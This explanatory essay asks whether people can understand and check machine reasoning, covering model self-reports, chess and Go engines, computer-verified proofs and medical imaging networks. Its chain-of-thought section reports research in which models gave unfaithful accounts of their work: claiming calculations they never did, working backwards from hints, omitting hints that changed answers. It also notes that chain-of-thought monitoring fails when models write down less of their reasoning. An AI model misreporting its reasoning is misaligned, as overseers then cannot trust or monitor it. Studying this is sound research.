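### A model's account of its own arithmetic

When someone asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the model may describe a method it did not use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Using circuit tracing, they found that the model used two paths at once, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out its last digit.

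Suppose the first path places the sum between 88 and 97. The second gives its last digit as 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer is 95. Neither path needs to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such help. There was no reason for its explanation to match the method it uses. Training rewards a model for predicting the text that usually follows a request for an explanation, and when people write that text, they usually describe the method taught in school.

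*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports the claim about the calculation. It reports the same types of features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, including one for the last digit of the sum. This makes it less likely that the two paths are an artifact of Anthropic's tools, but it isn't evidence of how often models misdescribe their methods.

Many people also add by estimating the sum and checking the last digit, and anyone who can add can follow the explanation above. A false self-report can therefore hide a method that is easy to understand.

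### People who explain their own choices

People also give confident explanations that don't match the causes of their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

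In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising that pair made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

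Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people found this only after the experimenter, Norman Maier, casually set a cord in motion, but fewer than a third of them reported that the hint had helped. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

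Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, without observing the process that produced it. Such explanations are sometimes right, when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Their theory fits the arithmetic example well, since carrying the 1 is a plausible way to add 36 and 59.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this reading of the stockings study, arguing that it confuses the process of deciding with the causes of that process. Someone may know that she compared the stockings and preferred one pair without knowing that its position made her prefer it. But this argument would not apply to the model that added 36 and 59, because its explanation was wrong about the steps of the calculation.

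People also give false self-reports, but they still understand one another fairly well. They check each other's explanations against behavior. Researchers can also check a machine's explanations against its activations, but nobody could check the shoppers' explanations in a comparable way.

### How far the chain of thought can be trusted

Many models write out a chain of thought, the working that comes before the final answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the model also calculates inside its layers at every word, and nothing forces it to write all of that down.

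Anthropic's researchers found examples of both faithful and unfaithful written reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found features inside the model for the square root of 64, which matched the step the model wrote. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

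When given a hint about the answer to such a problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. If the hint is that the answer is 4, and the last step multiplies the cosine by 5, the model can write that the cosine is 0.8 as if it had calculated that value. The multiplication is then correct, so a reader who checks only that step will find nothing wrong.

Checking a chain of thought this way takes a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits they could see for a prompt of tens of words, and chains of thought can run to thousands of words.

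Yanda Chen and colleagues used an easier test in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked a model the same question with and without a hint. When the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. So the chain of thought usually left out something that had changed the answer, much as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings.

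These figures do not mean that models leave out 61 to 75% of all their reasoning steps. A hint can change a model's answer without any written working, but the model may need to write down intermediate results to do a long multiplication. A chain of thought is likely to be more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem, though it may still leave out why the model chose one approach over another.

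The text can also become harder to read during training. In its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes R1-Zero, a model it trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its chains of thought were often hard to read and mixed several languages. When the company added a reward for using one language, the text became more readable, but the model performed slightly worse. A reward for correct answers does not itself favor text that people can read. Still, someone who knows both Chinese and English can follow text that switches between them, so mixed language is not in itself a sign of incomprehensible reasoning.

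Some models can reason without writing anything down. In their 2024 paper *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Shibo Hao and colleagues modified a small model, GPT-2, to pass on its intermediate results without turning them into words. Normally a model converts its last-layer activations into one word and uses that word's embedding as its next input. The modified model uses the activations themselves as the next input.

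A choice among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens carries at most 16 bits of information, while the model's activations are a list of at least 768 numbers. The activations can therefore represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word usually commits the model to one. On a set of logic puzzles that required planning, the modified model got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for a version that wrote out its reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the modified model got 34.1% right and the other version got 42.9%.

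Nobody can read these intermediate steps as text, so researchers have to go back to tools for reading activations. The puzzles used simple rules that people can follow, and a model that solves them without words may still be using ordinary logic.

Developers also read chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. This works only to the extent that the text reflects what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI described the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as less monitorable. This can happen when a model writes down fewer of its steps or when its wording is harder to follow, and neither would show that the model uses concepts people could not learn.

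## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues found chess concepts inside AlphaZero and used example positions to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their study, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025, is the most direct test of whether people can learn a superhuman machine's concepts. The conclusions it supports depend heavily on how the researchers chose the concepts.

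### From AlphaZero's search to a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates which side is winning. The search then builds a tree of possible moves and replies, guided by the network. AlphaZero plays the first move of the line that comes out best.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts behind whole plans. In each position they compared the line AlphaZero chose with a worse line from the same search tree. The chosen line might be better because it made White's pieces more active, for example, or because it prevented the loss of a piece. The researchers ignored pairs in which the two lines were about equally good, because the choice between them was arbitrary.

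For the other pairs, they looked for a vector *v* that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activations at the same step of the worse line. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The sum on the left is the L1 norm of *v*. Minimising it sets most entries of *v* to zero, which fits their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

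Suppose a layer has only three activations. At the first step, the chosen line's activations exceed the other line's by (2, 3, −1), and at the second step by (2, −1, 1). We want a vector that scores the chosen line at least 2 higher at each step. Some margin is needed because a vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written. The vector (1, 0, 0) achieves this margin with an L1 norm of 1. The smallest solution that doesn't use the first activation is (0, 2, 4), with a norm of 6. The method therefore keeps the first activation and ignores the other two.

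A real layer can have 16,384 activations, so many vectors will fit a few comparisons by chance. To rule out some of these vectors, the researchers added comparisons with worse lines that branch off later in the chosen line.

Schut and colleagues decided which layers to search by running positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. At each layer, they counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19 there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmaster games, a difference of about 5%. The boards themselves varied in slightly fewer directions in AlphaZero's games, so the difference doesn't come from those games having more varied positions. They take this as evidence that machine-only concepts exist, but the evidence is loose, because a direction in which activations vary need not help anyone choose a move.

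### Which concepts reached the players

To avoid ideas that any club player knows, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so the stronger one would score about 61% of the points against the weaker.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected more positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a worse one. For the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

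The researchers also trained comparison students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students trained on positions illustrating a concept learned to handle that concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. They also did better than the comparison students on random positions, so the examples may have taught good chess in general as well as the concept.

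This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers checked the rest for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept vector from the *k* main directions found in human games, and then from the *k* main directions found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero's directions).

In a simple example, the vector is (3, 4) and each source has one direction. If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), five times that direction gives (3, 4) exactly, so the error is 0 and the novelty is 16 − 0 = 16.

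The researchers kept a concept if this number was positive for every *k* they tried. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests. The novelty test compares AlphaZero with moves grandmasters have played, which reflect only part of what they know. It also accepts any positive difference, however small.

### The move Qc1

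In one of the puzzles, Black's king stands on f8 with weakened defences, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would keep up the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5).

AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row on the side of the board away from the black king. White's other pieces start to regroup on that side too. This eases the pressure on the king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

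"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" roughly describes one of AlphaZero's concepts as dynamic manoeuvres with pieces across the whole board. Any strong player understands that description but can't tell from it when to abandon a promising attack. The grandmasters had to work that out from examples.

### The grandmasters' results

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names, so readers cannot tell who did best.

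The experiment had three phases:

1. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's best lines.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player worked on different concepts, 13 in all. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

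| Player | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** | **22** |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently by counting the 7 correct answers out of 16.

All four players improved. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The players called some of the ideas "very interesting" and one "something new", though they found the positions very complicated.

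The players improved on eight concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small, unless they calculated it in some unusual way. Scores rose by at least one puzzle on eight concepts and fell by at least one on two, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still more than luck would usually produce.

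The results for single concepts are mostly noise. Suppose teaching raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 50% for every concept. With four puzzles before teaching and four after, the player would still fail to improve on about a third of the concepts by chance. That is four or five of the 13, and the study found five. The failures are therefore not evidence that those concepts were too hard to learn.

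### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The players might also have learned to distrust their first choice after a session in which the obvious move was repeatedly wrong. If a player's second choice was often AlphaZero's move, her score would have risen even if she had learned no particular concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level already look for surprising moves when they analyse, so the puzzles were less likely to have taught them that habit. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

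A control group could study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about unrelated concepts and then take the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison with student networks. Recruiting more world champions would be hard, but the researchers could also have given each player extra puzzles in the final test on a concept that player had not studied. If scores rose just as much on those puzzles, the cause would have to be more general than the concepts.

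The Lichess post raises a different doubt with another puzzle, in which the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved and the black king is less safe. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stands better, but the sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

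Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness like this is a familiar idea. The post's author suspects that grandmasters often see such an idea but reject it because they miss an important move several turns later. If so, AlphaZero's advantage would come from better calculation rather than from a concept that people lack. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4, which fits both explanations.

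Researchers could test whether players lack a concept or only calculate badly by letting them ask a program to evaluate any line they propose. Players who only calculate badly should then solve many of the puzzles before any teaching, while players who lack the concept would seldom think of the right line to ask about.

Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles. AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The players may have known the ideas but not when to apply them. A concept built from familiar ideas is probably easier to learn than one with no familiar parts, especially from only four worked examples.

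### What the selection leaves out

Nobody tried to teach any of the rejected vectors to a person, so the 97.6% does not measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people cannot learn. Schut and colleagues expected many of their candidate vectors to represent known concepts or to fit only a single position. Some of the rejected vectors may have represented useful concepts that take thousands of examples to learn.

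The selection also used a machine, an earlier copy of AlphaZero, as the student. This copy has the same design as the final version, so it may easily learn things that people find hard. If it could learn a concept but no human could, the concept would still have passed both tests. A grandmaster would then never have improved on the puzzles for that concept, but four puzzles are too few to tell this apart from bad luck.

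The study is evidence that the best players can learn some concepts that are rare or absent in human games, even when nobody explains them in words. It doesn't estimate how many others they could learn. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and it assumes that one concept explains each plan.

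Other researchers cannot repeat the search exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But the puzzles are public, so they could be given to new players with a proper control group. Researchers could also try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them play moves against AlphaZero to see its replies. A player could then find out why Rxh5 fails, instead of only seeing that AlphaZero doesn't play it.

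### Human Go since AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since 2016 without anyone extracting concepts from activations for them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

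The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

The players also became more inventive. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their data, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10 therefore scores 50. Scores had tended to fall because more sequences were on record each year, but they rose after 2016 as players began to depart from known sequences earlier.

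Players' new moves improved more than their familiar ones. Before the strong programs appeared, new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, a possibility Shin and colleagues tested in several ways. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games were unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

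Training methods or tournaments might also have changed around 2016. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's influence on elite players, describes a natural experiment that makes this less likely to be the main cause. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Another study in the review found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

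Players certainly copied some moves. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. This finding and the tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that players learned particular moves from the programs and something they could use in new positions.

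We cannot tell from these records what the players learned. A player's moves would improve whether she had learned a concept only the machine knew or found out that a familiar formation was worth less than her teachers had told her.

People also remain far behind the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Part of that gap comes from the machine's search, so the gap does not measure how many concepts people still lack.

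### Engines whose moves a weaker player can follow

Chess players often copy an engine's recommended move and then don't know how to continue. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) presents engines designed to avoid this problem. It defines a strong player's move as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. A move can meet this definition even if it has no short explanation.

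Hamade and colleagues needed a weak partner that plays like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that a strong engine with its search cut short is a poor substitute. Weakened versions of the engine Stockfish matched human players' moves only 33 to 41% of the time, and their moves were no more typical of weak players than of strong ones. The team therefore used Maia, a program trained on human games at a chosen level. Their version imitates players better than only about a fifth of those on Lichess.

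In one type of game, each side has a strong engine and a copy of Maia, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays. One of the new engines, the expector, averages the chance of winning over the possible results of the next coin tosses and chooses the move with the highest average. For example, a sharp move might give a 90% chance if the strong engine plays next but 30% if Maia does, for an average of 60%. A quiet move with chances of 70% and 66% averages 68%, so the expector chooses it.

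Teams with the expector scored 66.5% against teams led by a small version of Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess, the expector scored only 14% against Leela. Its own moves in the team games were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the moves of its weak partner, Maia, lowered them by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Part of this difference arose because the expector led the opposing Maia into mistakes, rather than because it made its own partner's task easier.

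They also tried a game called hand and brain, in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weaker partner decides where to move it. Their best engine scored 60% against Leela in this game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he does something similar with weaker human partners, choosing a move that isn't the best because it suits them better.

Maia is a program that does not learn during these games, so the results do not show that people would understand the new engines better or improve by playing with them. The engines also adapt to a weak partner, whereas Schut and colleagues tried to improve the player. An engine like the expector might avoid a plan like Qc1 if its partner could not carry it out, which would give a human partner fewer chances to learn the idea.

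## Relying on results that nobody understands

A chess player who can't follow an engine's plan can still see that the engine won. People may be able to rely on other machine results in the same way if they can check them without understanding them. Mathematics has the strictest check, because a computer can test every step of a proof. In medicine, researchers can compare a network's answers with patients' records, but many other questions can't be checked in either of these ways.

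### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians met this problem long before modern AI. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that any such arrangement would lead to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements, far more work than anyone could repeat by hand.

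The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who can at first follow the proofs of a genius among them called Simon. Later Simon announces results that nobody else can verify, and they accept these because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have good evidence that computers are reliable. Belief in the theorem then depends partly on that evidence, so it is partly empirical.

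Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability helps people check a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, Appel and Haken changed only the method of checking.

Checking by people is not certain either. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than oranges in a greengrocer's pile. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and declared themselves 99% sure. Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole argument. This took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

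### How a proof assistant checks each step

Hales used proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. The one most popular with mathematicians now is Lean, which has a shared library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. Since *a* and *b* are even, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
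2. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*, by substitution.
3. And 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), by a rule of arithmetic already in the library.
4. So *a* + *b* is twice a whole number, which is the definition of even.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against the rule that is supposed to justify it. If step 3 ended in 2(*m* + *n*) + 1, the kernel would reject it. The kernel follows the same procedure whether a proof has four lines or four million. Xataka compares it to an auditor who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing the business.

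In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a different proof assistant, Coq, to check the four-colour theorem, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their computer. Tymoczko's empirical element remains, since people still have to trust a machine, but they mainly have to trust one small program, the kernel, which they can read and rewrite. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

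The proof checker Lean can accept a proof of a statement that isn't what the author meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which include 0 in Lean. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a different mistake could make a statement easier to prove than the author intended.

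Somebody therefore has to understand what the statement means, even if nobody understands why it is true. This is usually quick, but one recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, with an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

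Only about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. In his post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more. The withdrawn and revised papers make up about 2% of the release, but this is not an error rate because specialists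 had only had time to examine a few of the papers.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results in OpenAI's AI mathematics papers to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view. It also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* reprints an article in which a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so hard to understand that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

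Part of this difficulty is bad writing, which human experts can sometimes fix. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day. They had checked the argument, simplified it and put it into terms their colleagues could use. But nobody could supply nine experts per result for 372 groups of results.

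Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for every result. Scientific American reported complaints from experts that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### When the checked proof is not the written one

A theorem may come with both a paper for people and a Lean proof for the computer, and the two may not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple case. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

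*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that gives −1, although *p*(0) is 1. The right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the original argument was sound.

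Bastounis and colleagues then looked at the solution OpenAI announced in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it bounds, while the closest Lean theorem requires five more. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean proof does not verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

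The paper could then explain the result plausibly without faithfully explaining the proof that Lean checked. A mathematician who studied the paper would learn a method but would need to check it separately. As a partial remedy, *Unit* (2026) proposes arranging formal proofs so that their named steps can be compared with those of a detailed written proof. It presents this comparison as evidence of whether the two proofs match, not as a guarantee that they do.

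### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest gap so far between checking a proof and understanding it dates from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, from 1859, states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a Lean library of 17 million lines instead of a traditional proof. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

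A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

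Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments himself. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. It also reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem.

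Nobody has shown that the proof contains alien concepts. The library's only direct dependency is Mathlib, so every new term in it has a definition that leads back to terms people wrote. Those definitions may still be long and hard to motivate. But the obstacle people have described so far is length, as in the longest chess endgames. Researchers are looking for shorter explanations. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result largely a victory for human mathematics, because it draws on structures people built.

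Caraiani also said that mathematicians need to know why a result is true as well as that it is true. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the proof spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties in his own work. Yet he doubts that anyone understands the proof, which nobody had yet verified. Kim can use the theorem without understanding its proof, but he can't adapt the method to a related problem, and if the proof is wrong, any of his results that depend on it may be wrong too.

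In other cases, outsiders cannot check the result at all. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can examine the proof, they have only the company's word, which puts them in the same position as Simon's colleagues.

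### A patient's sex in a retinal photograph

Researchers can check a medical network's answers against patient records, even though the network supplies no proof. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 patients from one source and 999 from another. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, they would rate the man's photograph as more likely to come from a man 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs showed a patient's sex.

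Poplin's team mapped the areas of the image that most affected the network's answer. When the network predicted sex, these areas included the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. Such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not what information it gets from them.

Parsa Delavari and colleagues went further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained their own network and used similar maps to form 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again on a third set. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. If none of the 14 differences were real and each test had a 5%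 chance of a false alarm, the expected number to pass both tests would be 14 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.035.

They then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did much better, with a gain of 2.63 standard deviations.

So people learned to see something that, as far as anyone knew, only machines could detect. The experiment is less informative about the network. It shows that the eyes differ in these five ways, but the network may also use other differences, or combine these in a way nobody has described.

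### Recorded race in an X-ray

Researchers have had less success explaining how networks predict race from medical scans. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from these images.

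Gichoya's team tested the obvious explanations, such as body size and diseases that are more common in some groups. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and the pattern of diseases reached only 0.61. Breast density in mammograms also reached 0.61. Bone density did not seem to explain the result either, since the networks still did well after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays. The networks did well even on images that the researchers had filtered until a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

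Later work has partly explained how the networks predict race from X-rays. Burns and colleagues (2023) reduced chest X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey. A program could predict race better than chance from these counts alone. In 2024 William Lotter found that the networks' predictions depended partly on how technicians had taken and processed the images, including the view and the contrast. Some of the signal may therefore come from differences in how hospitals image patients rather than from the patients' bodies. Neither finding accounts for all of the networks' accuracy, and nobody has yet taught radiologists to do what the networks do.

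The missing explanation matters more here than for the retina. A network that looks for disease could use race as a shortcut without anyone noticing. Suppose doctors had often missed a disease in Black patients, and engineers trained a network on their diagnoses. The network could learn to miss the same cases. Its score would still look good, because the engineers would measure it against the same faulty records. Checking the network's results for each racial group against a more reliable test would reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to do it.

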